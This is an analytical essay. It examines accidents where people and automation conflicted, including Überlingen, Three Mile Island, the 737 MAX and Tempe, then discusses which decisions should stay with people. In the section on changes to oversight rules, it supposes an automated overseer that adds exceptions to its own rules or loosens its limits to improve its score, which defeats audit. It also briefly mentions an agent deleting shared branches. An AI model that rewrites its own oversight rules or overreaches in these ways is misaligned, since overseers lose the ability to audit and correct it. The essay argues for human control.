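A doctor who disagrees with an AI system about an acne cream can usually settle the matter the next day. When pilots or reactor operators are in conflict with an automated system, they may have only seconds or minutes to decide whether the person or the machine controls what happens. Accident investigators have reconstructed several such conflicts in detail, including the information available to the operators and the machines at the time.

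### Überlingen: a controller against a collision-avoidance system

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two were flying at the same height on paths that crossed near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. TCAS first warns crews of nearby traffic, and if a collision still looks likely, it instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend.

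The table gives the sequence from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). BFU is the German bureau that investigates aircraft accidents.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
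| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instruction to descend. On the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on that flight pointed out that their TCAS instruction was to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended until they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

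Air traffic control had failed first. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and, without his knowledge, the visual conflict alert. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the conflict about two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone.

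TCAS's instructions were also based on better information than the controller's. The system had coordinated the two escape manoeuvres, while the controller did not know that the Boeing was descending. He told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was ahead to their right, when it was on their left.

The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. They might also have done so if both had ignored it, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. A rule about which instruction takes priority therefore protects people only if everyone involved follows the same rule.

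Pilots had no common rule for whether to obey TCAS or a controller when the two conflicted. BFU found the international and national rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) require pilots to obey TCAS whatever a controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO now gives TCAS priority, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, an article on a website for pilots.

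Some crews still follow the controller instead of TCAS. Swiss investigators reported in 2013 on a near miss in which one crew followed TCAS at first and then switched to the controller's instructions. The two aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

### Three Mile Island: operators against automatic cooling

At the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, the operators had much more time but misunderstood what was happening. On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened and then stuck, letting cooling water escape. The control room indicator showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators believed it had closed.

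Emergency pumps started automatically after two minutes. The operators judged the amount of water in the system by a gauge whose reading was rising because pockets of steam had formed elsewhere, so they feared that the system was overfilling. According to the chronology in NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), they switched off one pump after about four and a half minutes and a second after about ten and a half.

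The leak continued for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. The small release of radiation had no detectable health effects, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) agreed that the operators had turned a minor incident into a major accident, but did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause. The operators' training had not prepared them for a serious accident, and their procedures were confusing. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. No instrument showed directly that the cooling water was turning to steam.

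The President's Commission reported that the operators had cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. If they had left the flow alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

Roger Mattson, a senior safety official at the NRC, told the commission that people in the field had seen the operator as "a force for good", so leaving operators out of a safety analysis seemed cautious. It would have been cautious if operators could only add protection, but these operators had switched off another safety layer.

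The industry's division of labour was sensible in principle. Equipment responded automatically to large pipe breaks, which need action within seconds, while people could handle smaller leaks, which develop slowly. But engineers and regulators had concentrated on large breaks and given little thought to what operators would need in a small one. The operators' instruments misled them, so the extra time helped them little.

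The NRC then took three attempts to write a rule on overrides:

- On 1 April, NRC's *Bulletin 79-05* (1979) told plants with similar reactors to make sure that operators did not override automatic safety functions "without sufficient cause".
- On 5 April, the next version dropped that exception. It also set measurable conditions for stopping the emergency pumps. For example, the pumps had to have run for 20 minutes, with the water at least 50 degrees below its boiling point at that pressure. Operators were not to rely on the misleading gauge alone.
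- On 21 April, NRC's *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) allowed an override if continued automatic operation would make the plant unsafe, for instance by threatening the reactor vessel.

The first version would probably not have prevented the accident, because the operators thought they had sufficient cause. The second could have forced them to keep pumping even when pumping was dangerous. The final version gives the machine priority by default and ties most exceptions to conditions that operators can measure.

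An override can also stay in place after the reason for it has passed. Three months before the accident, the NRC's *Manual Override (Bypass) of Safety System Actuation Signals* (1978) had warned of two events in which manual overrides unintentionally disabled valves that should have sealed the reactor building automatically. The operators did not know, because the control room did not continuously indicate it.

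### The 737 MAX: software acting on one faulty sensor

Giving priority to automation is dangerous when the automation has bad data. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, crashed within minutes of take-off, killing 346 people. Software called MCAS pushed the nose down when the wings seemed to meet the air at too steep an angle. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights the sensor in use gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

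In principle the pilots could overrule MCAS. Switches on the control column interrupted it for a few seconds, and cut-out switches stopped it altogether. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the same faulty sensor was setting off other warnings. The Ethiopian crew used the cut-out switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface back by hand, so they restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

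Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct such a fault within seconds. The crews therefore had formal authority to override the software but too little knowledge, time or physical strength to do so.

Regulators grounded the aircraft, and Boeing changed the software before US flights resumed in late 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. A disagreement shows that one sensor is wrong but not which one, so switching off is the cautious response. MCAS also acts only once for each high reading, and weakly enough that pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the column.

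An earlier crash had led to a similar change. In 1994 the pilots of China Airlines Flight 140 tried to continue a landing while the autopilot was in a mode for abandoning it. Their control inputs did not override the autopilot, and the aircraft stalled. The manufacturer later changed that type of autopilot so that pilots could always override it.

### Petrov and the false missile warning

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. This is the best-known case of a person rightly disbelieving a machine, but there is no public accident report, and most of the details come from later recollections.

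He reasoned that a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that the satellites registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches. Soviet engineers reportedly later added a cross-check against a satellite in a different orbit.

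Petrov had some independent evidence, but it was not conclusive. Radar would detect missiles only later in their flight, and an attacker might have had a reason to launch only five. Petrov later said he had never been certain. His decision is easier to defend by its consequences, since a false report of an attack could have contributed to a nuclear war. He could not launch missiles himself, so his superiors could still have decided differently if radar had then confirmed the attack.

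People have also stopped harmful actions by AI agents. AISI's *Incident Report* on its cyber testing in July 2026 describes a human reviewer who refused a harmful code change, but adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

### Tempe: an operator who was not watching

In Tempe, Arizona, a person was there to correct the machine but was not supervising it. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds.

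The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Even then, the car did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. Uber had also ruled out emergency braking when it could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

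The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. It named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

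The Uber operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode since her training, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation.

Uber had also removed two layers. The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. The brakes also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, a car with its braking system on avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the videos.

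After the crash, Uber removed the delay and allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on and worked with Volvo to set rules for which system would take priority. It also put a second operator back in each car and monitored their attention in real time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

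### Automation that takes over from the pilot

Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that can override the pilot in one narrow situation. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

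In May 2016 a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and his aircraft went into a steep dive. An instructor in another aircraft shouted at him to recover from the dive. The student's aircraft had an automated system that pulled it out of the dive as he was regaining consciousness. The pilot was the safety layer that failed, and no warning could have helped while he was unconscious.

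The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten F-16s and their pilots, and the US military has since added it to the F-35. Some of those pilots might have recovered by themselves, so the count may overstate the benefit.

The system intervenes at almost the last moment because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. Intervening earlier would leave a larger safety margin but interrupt more deliberate manoeuvres, and pilots might then switch the system off. Pilots can also override it during a recovery. They might do so by mistake, but the override lets a conscious pilot regain control if the map or navigation data are wrong.

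### When each side should have priority

The table compares the cases. The judgments about who had the better information have the benefit of hindsight.

| Case | Who prevailed | Time available | Who had better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | Controller | About 35 seconds | Collision-avoidance system |
| Three Mile Island | Operators | Minutes to hours | Automatic cooling system |
| 737 MAX | Software | Minutes | Pilots |
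| Missile warning | Petrov | Minutes | Petrov |
| Tempe | Nobody, until too late | Less than 6 seconds | An attentive operator, had there been one |
| F-16 | Automatic system | Seconds | Automatic system |

As Bainbridge argued, a process that can fail within seconds needs an automatic response. But having more time does not ensure that people will find the fault. At Three Mile Island, the operators failed to find the leak for more than two hours.

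The operators who wrongly overruled a machine at Three Mile Island and the machine that wrongly overruled pilots on the 737 MAX had each relied on a single misleading instrument. In response, the NRC told operators to check other readings, and Boeing similarly made MCAS compare two sensors. When people and machines disagree, priority should go to the side with evidence the other lacks, provided the same fault could not have corrupted that evidence.

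**Cost of a wrong stop.** Suppose a warning has a probability p of being right. If a needless intervention costs C and a missed danger costs H, it is worth intervening when:

p > C / (C + H)

If a crash is 999 times as bad as an unnecessary pull-up, the system should pull up whenever the chance of a crash exceeds one in 1,000. If the intervention is a nuclear counterattack, launching it unnecessarily would do enormous harm, so even a very convincing warning may not justify it.

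C should also include indirect costs. Other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, so needless hard braking could have caused accidents too. But Uber's design gave that risk too much weight, because its software withheld hard braking even when a collision was certain.

For many actions by AI agents, C is small. Pausing a command to delete a database delays it by only a few minutes, so either a person or an automated overseer should be able to do it, and neither should be able to release the other's block without new evidence. But some stops are dangerous. Halting an agent halfway through repairing a hospital's network could leave the network worse off than finishing the repair or never starting it. The operators' mistake at Three Mile Island was also to stop something. Designers therefore have to work out which state is safe before they give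 anyone a stop button.

The three conditions can conflict. For example, a machine may be the only one fast enough to act but rely on a sensor that often fails. It is then better to improve the sensor, or to slow the process so that a person has time to check, because giving either the machine or the person the last word would be unsafe.

### Rescues that nobody investigated

Accident reports are a biased sample of conflicts between people and machines, because investigators usually start work after serious harm. Suppose crews overrule a warning system 1,000 times in a year, preventing 50 accidents and causing two. Investigators might report on only those two, and someone reading the reports would conclude that the crews should have obeyed the machine. Accident reports also leave out the many times a crew follows a TCAS instruction and lands safely.

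One such rescue happened the day before the Lion Air crash. The same aircraft had the same fault, but with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, the crew used the cut-out switches and flew on to Jakarta. Their report left out much of what had happened, so the next crew did not learn how serious the fault was or how the earlier crew had dealt with it.

Three Mile Island had a precedent too. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same supplier, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and someone closed a second valve after about 20 minutes, so there were no serious consequences. An engineer at the supplier urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it had not done so when the Three Mile Island accident happened 13 months later.

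When the Überlingen collision happened, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, was still preparing a safety bulletin on incidents with the same system. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002) describes seven events in which nobody died. In five, crews responded inadequately to the system and made the situation less safe, while in the other two an accurate response greatly improved safety. In one of the five, a controller busy with another conflict gave an instruction opposite to the system's.

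Such records let an organisation learn from a conflict before a similar one kills someone. A firm that uses AI agents could log every disagreement between a person and an automated overseer, whether or not harm follows, and investigate a random sample of them, along with some cases in which the two agreed.

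## Arguments about which decisions should stay with people

Accident investigators can ask who had the better information because everyone involved wanted the same outcome. Other decisions also raise the question of whether a machine should make them at all. Many people would object to a machine sentencing someone to prison, even if it made fewer mistakes than judges.

There are two main arguments for reserving a decision for people. The accuracy argument is that people decide such cases better than machines. The legitimacy argument is that a person ought to decide them even if a machine would be right more often. Critics of autonomous weapons use both, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). These critics doubt that robots can make the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as the one between soldiers and civilians.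 Some also think it wrong in principle for a machine to control life and death, however advanced it is.

### What error rates can settle

Evidence on error rates can support or refute the accuracy argument. In a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) gave child protection workers an algorithm to help them choose which cases to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the researchers estimate that workers using the algorithm would do better than the algorithm alone. That estimate is a good reason to keep the workers, but a better algorithm could reverse it. The workers could also lose skill through lack of practice, as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* warns.

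The legitimacy argument is much harder to test by comparing error rates. Suppose officials get 5% of 10,000 benefit claims wrong and a program would get 2% wrong. The accuracy argument for keeping the officials fails, because they would make 300 more wrong decisions. Someone who thinks claimants are owed a decision from a person can accept those figures and still want the officials, though they would have to explain why this is worth 300 errors. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives the example of a system that classifies benefit claims correctly but leaves people no meaningful way to challenge the rule, a problem that greater accuracy would not solve.

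Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, take the legitimacy argument furthest. They describe a "Non-Delegable Core" of government decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or need moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. They want a person to take part in making these decisions, however good the machine is, because a machine cannot bear responsibility. They do not accept review by a second AI system as a substitute, because the chain of authority would still not end with someone the public can sanction or remove. They acknowledge that algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and challenge, but argue that these advantages do not establish who is accountable for the decision.

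In Engin and colleagues' own account of traditional government, ministers have long answered for decisions made under their authority, most of which they never saw. It is not obvious why a minister who can answer for a clerk's decision cannot answer for a program's. Engin and colleagues could reply that the clerk is a person who can give reasons and take responsibility. But they concede that the better a system performs, the harder it is for anyone to second-guess it, so the person they want present may have less and less to contribute. Green warned that a reviewer who only signs off on decisions can make a flawed system look legitimate.

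### Irreversible and severe consequences

People often want to reserve irreversible decisions for humans because no appeal can undo them. Irreversibility is a reason to check before acting, but it does not determine whether a person or an automated system should do the checking. If an agent proposes to delete the only copy of a firm's customer records, any review has to happen before the command runs, and a short delay for a person to do it does little harm. A mid-air collision is just as irreversible, but pilots defer to the collision-avoidance system because a person may be too slow.

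Some decisions that are formally reversible are very hard to undo in practice. Engin and colleagues give the example of building an algorithm into a benefits system. Later governments may find the algorithm very hard to remove once other arrangements depend on it. The decision to adopt it may therefore need more human attention than any single case it handles.

Severity is the other common criterion. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches human involvement to risk, so people monitor low-risk systems but take an active part in riskier decisions. For example, if an AI system predicts a safety problem in a clinical trial, a researcher would approve, change or reject its recommendation. This is sensible if the researcher can spot a bad recommendation. But severity only measures how much harm a mistake would do, and the machine may be less likely than a person to make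 one. In Anthropic's trial with paid testers, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, so leaving the most dangerous commands to people like these testers would have increased the harm.

Judging severity one action at a time also misses harm that builds up. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students who need supervision. No single refusal is serious enough to send to a person, and the problem appears only when someone looks at the whole week.

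### Contested values and new situations

An agency that looks for benefit fraud must decide how many honest claimants it may wrongly suspect for each fraudster it catches. The agency can use data to learn the effects of each threshold for suspicion, but not to settle which threshold is fair. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) argues that people's equal standing and their right to govern themselves collectively are reasons to put such power under democratic control.

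Once people have settled a dispute about values, though, applying the result may take little judgment. Voters may disagree about whether the speed limit on a road should be 20 or 30 mph, but a camera can measure how fast a car was going. When values are contested, it makes more sense for people to decide the rule together than to leave each case to an individual official. Officials disagree too, so the outcome would depend partly on who got the case, as it did with the bail judges.

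In a new situation, a machine may rely on a pattern that no longer holds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background. It would label a husky in the snow a wolf, a mistake that someone who knows dogs would probably avoid. But people also do badly in unfamiliar situations, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. When neither the machine nor its operators can identify what is happening, it is often better to move to a safe state, if there is one, and gather more information.

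### Effects on individual rights

If the state proposes to take a child from its parents, the family can reasonably expect to speak to someone who will listen and give reasons, and who can change the outcome. A program might predict the risk to the child more accurately than a person would, but the family would still have a claim to that hearing.

Paying a benefit to someone who plainly qualifies also affects a right, but requiring an official's approval would only delay the money. Whether a decision affects a right is therefore a better criterion for decisions that refuse something or take it away. People should still review favourable decisions in aggregate, because a system could approve one group's claims more readily than another's.

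### Changes to the oversight rules themselves

When people set the limit that an automated oversight body applies, they can check the body's decisions against it. For example, if the rule is to block every deletion of a live database and the body wrongly allows one in a hundred, an auditor can find the mistakes by comparing its decisions with the rule.

Suppose the body can also amend the rule, and it adds an exception for databases it classifies as unused. The same deletions go ahead, but the auditor finds nothing wrong because they now comply with the rule. The exception also applies to every later case. If the body can change who audits it or who may switch it off, people could lose the means of reversing its changes. Even a system that isn't malicious could do this, because if a firm judges its overseer by how few complaints it causes, the overseer can easily improve its score by loosening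 the limits.

US administrative law deals with a similar problem, because Congress gives expert agencies power that it cannot supervise in detail. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, explains that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws that give them their powers. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI systems. For example, an AI system might work out a threshold for when a model needs a full risk evaluation, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it.

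The Supreme Court's concern is relevant because applying a rule can gradually change it. An overseer that must block "unreasonable" risks decides, case by case, what counts as unreasonable. People therefore need to review both the overseer's interpretations of the rules and any formal amendments to them.

Some changes should still be automatic. If an overseer detects a new kind of attack at three in the morning, it should be able to block the attack immediately. Its owner could let it tighten the limits for 24 hours, after which the change would lapse unless a person confirmed it. Loosening the limits would always need a person's approval. Tightening can also do harm, for example by making it harder to appeal against the overseer, so the overseer should not be able to change the rules on appeals.

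### Meaningful human control

Reserving a decision for a person achieves little if that person cannot influence the outcome. "Meaningful human control" began as a demand in the debate about autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define it precisely enough for designers to use. In their view, someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but not in control. They set two necessary conditions:

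- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. If those reasons or facts were different, it would act differently.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The coding agent that tried to delete old branches from a shared server illustrates a possible test for tracking. If it would have issued the same command whether the user meant the shared branches or only local ones, it was not tracking the user's reasons.

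Tracing can fail even if everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails here because no one person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use.

An autonomous system could meet both conditions without a person approving each action, provided it worked within suitable limits and someone understood it well enough. Designers can also make the task easier by changing the surroundings, for instance by giving self-driving cars their own lanes if the cars cannot deal safely with cyclists. Control does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is still in control of it.

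Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition leaves open whose reasons a system should track and how closely, because they think this depends on the setting. A welfare ministry might want its software to save money, while claimants want it to recognise need. The ministry and the claimants could both accept the two conditions and still disagree about whether the software meets them.

### Blame without control

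After an accident, people often blame whoever was nearest to the machine, even when that person had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the person protects the technology instead.

Elish's examples include Three Mile Island. Newspapers blamed human error, although the operators had misleading instruments and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that clogged just before the accident. Elish also applies the idea to the Uber crash in Tempe. It fits less well there, because the safety driver could probably have acted in time but was not watching the road.

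A rule that reserves decisions for people can shift blame onto officials who have little time to review each case. If an official has 15 seconds to approve each benefit refusal, the agency and its supplier can point to the official's signature when a refusal turns out to be wrong.

One reply is to hold the organisation that designed or deployed the system accountable instead, as the Dutch data protection authority did with the tax office. Baum and colleagues give a philosophical basis for this, arguing that whoever deploys an agent owes an explanation for harm within the scope of their role, even if they did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen it, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. Someone who owes an explanation may not deserve blame, and a good explanation may show this. If the agent failed to follow reasonable instructions, its provider is fully answerable too,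 and neither party can avoid explaining by pointing to the other.

This removes much of the need to involve a person in every decision just so that someone is responsible. It does less for the person affected. An explanation does not compensate them, and Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay. An explanation after the decision also does not give the family at risk of losing a child the hearing they need beforehand.

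### Setting limits in advance

Baum and colleagues also propose moving much of the human judgment to before the agent acts. If the research leader had to approve every email, there would be little point in having the agent. Under "anticipatory oversight", she would instead write down four things:

- what the agent is for, and which aims come first when they conflict
- what it may and may not do
- the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, such as her duty to her students
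- when it must stop and ask her

The agent works within these limits. Afterwards she reviews many of its actions and revises the instructions, perhaps adding that supervision requests take priority over interviews with journalists. An earlier proposal, *Meaningful human command* (2023), applies a similar idea to autonomous weapons by having commanders prepare "advance control directives" before deployment.

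An obvious objection is that nobody can foresee every case, and Engin and colleagues argue that people who write a rule have not decided the cases they failed to anticipate. Baum and colleagues accept that the instructions will be incomplete, and rely on regular revision and on the agent's duty to hand over cases it is unsure about. But the agent may not recognise an unforeseen case as unusual. Revision also comes too late for the first person harmed, which matters much more when the agent has sent out a confidential manuscript than when it has declined a meeting. Limits that hold whatever the agent concludes, such as blocking all attachments to outside addresses, would protect against some of these cases.

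Baum and colleagues acknowledge two other problems. A firm could produce instructions and inspection records that look like control but change nothing. Luck also matters, because two equally careful people may write similar instructions that miss the same case, and only one of them may encounter it. Their account covers one person supervising agents and would need more work to apply to a large organisation. They also think that today's agents probably do not meet the account's technical requirements, and that firms should postpone high-risk uses until agents do.

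### When affected people want a human decider

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two hiring systems. Each person made eight such choices, and the systems' features varied at random. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a system.

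| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A person decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants, then a person decides among those who pass | 25.7 |
| A person reviews a rejection on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
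| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Human involvement mattered to people about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. They valued an appeal almost equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants or 30%. If they valued appeals only for correcting mistakes, they should have valued them more at the higher error rate. This suggests that people want an appeal partly for its own sake, although the researchers did not tell them how often appeals succeeded.

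Job seekers may also have overestimated how much human review some systems offered. They liked having AI screen applicants first almost as much as having a person decide after AI suggestions, even though the person who decides never sees the applicants that AI screening rejects.

The preference for people was weaker in a study of welfare decisions. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, asked people in the United States and Britain to rate their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely AI). When the AI was as fast and accurate as public servants, the British average was 45.4, only slightly in favour of people. For each week cut from the wait for a decision, Americans would on average accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections, and the British 5.

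People who claimed benefits were less willing to let AI decide, by about six points on the scale in both countries. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. An agency that surveys the general public could therefore misjudge what claimants want. Telling participants about a way to challenge a rejection made no clear difference, perhaps because they were not choosing between systems with and without one.

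The welfare data come from 2022, and attitudes may have changed since. A preference for human deciders also does not prove that humans should decide, since someone may prefer a human who would treat them worse. Such preferences are still relevant if a decision's legitimacy depends partly on whether the people subject to it have reason to accept it.

### Three decisions

The table applies the six criteria to an AI agent's edit to a project file, the refusal of a welfare benefit, and the release of an AI model that could help people cause mass harm.

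| Criterion | Routine file change | Benefit refusal | Release of a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | No, if earlier versions exist | Partly, because back pay cannot undo weeks without income | Yes, once others have copies |
| Severe | Rarely | Often, for the claimant | Potentially, for a great many people |
| Contested values | No | Mostly in the rules | Yes |
| New situation | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually |
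| Individual rights | No | Yes | Yes, including those of people who never use it |
| Changes oversight rules | Only if the file contains them | No | Possibly, by setting a precedent |

A person does not need to approve every file edit, and requiring this would use up attention that riskier actions need. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) proposes automating low-risk actions, having a person confirm medium-risk ones, and requiring independent verification for high-risk ones. Under this proposal, the model that proposes an action also could not authorise it. An edit to the file that sets the agent's own permissions should therefore need a person's approval, however small the edit is.

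A program could approve benefit claims by itself, but only an official could refuse one. Suppose the program approves 8,000 of 10,000 claims. If each review takes 20 minutes, officials would need about 670 hours for the other 2,000, compared with more than 3,300 hours for all 10,000. They could use some of the time saved to speak to claimants and look for records that the program lacked.

This arrangement also avoids much of the conflict between accuracy and legitimacy. Officials cannot refuse anyone the program would have paid, so they cannot add to its wrongful refusals. They may approve some claims that the program would have rightly refused, which costs the agency money. If they simply confirm the program's recommendations, claimants gain nothing, so the agency should have officials decide a sample of cases without seeing the recommendation.

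After releasing a model, a company can withdraw it if it runs on the company's own computers, but cannot recall the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once people have downloaded them. People usually have time to deliberate before a release, so the case for automating the decision is weak. AI systems can help test the model and can block its release if it fails, but only people should be able to approve the release.

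It is less clear which people should decide whether to release an AI model. The company's executives know the model best, but they profit from releasing it, while many of those at risk have no say. The legitimacy argument therefore favours giving a public body some power over the release. Whoever approves it also needs to see the full test results and be free to delay the launch. Otherwise, if the model did serious harm, they would be in the "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for something they had little power to prevent.

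## What the law reserves for people

Organisations can choose which decisions to leave with people, but they may change their minds when human review becomes slow or expensive. Legislators have used three main techniques to bind them.

| Technique | Main example | When a person gets involved | What a regulator can check most easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to human review | Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation | Often after the decision, if the affected person asks | Whether the reviewer had the power to change the decision |
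| Duty to build systems that people can oversee | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | When the overseer sees a reason to step in | Whether the system has the required controls and instructions |
| Reservation of a decision to a person | California's rule on health insurers | Before a refusal takes effect | Who made the decision |

### The right to human review

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automatically refusing an online loan application is a typical example.

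The GDPR lets an organisation automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. As with other appeals, many people never use this one.

Green's warning that agencies can get around the word "solely" by having someone sign off applies here too. The Court of Justice of the EU made this workaround harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

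The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. Counting only the lender's step would have left a gap in applicants' protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have had to. The court also read Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it.

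After this judgment, whether Article 22 applies depends on how far the score determines the outcome, which a regulator can investigate. If a bank refuses 98% of applicants below a certain score, it is probably drawing strongly on the score. If it refuses 60%, the answer is less clear, because the court set no threshold. Under SCHUFA, a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions can be enough to bring the decisions within Article 22, even though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

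In February 2025 the court strengthened people's ability to contest such decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help.

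### What makes review meaningful

Joint guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, finalised in 2018, say that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies a machine's output without influencing the result, the decision still falls under Article 22.

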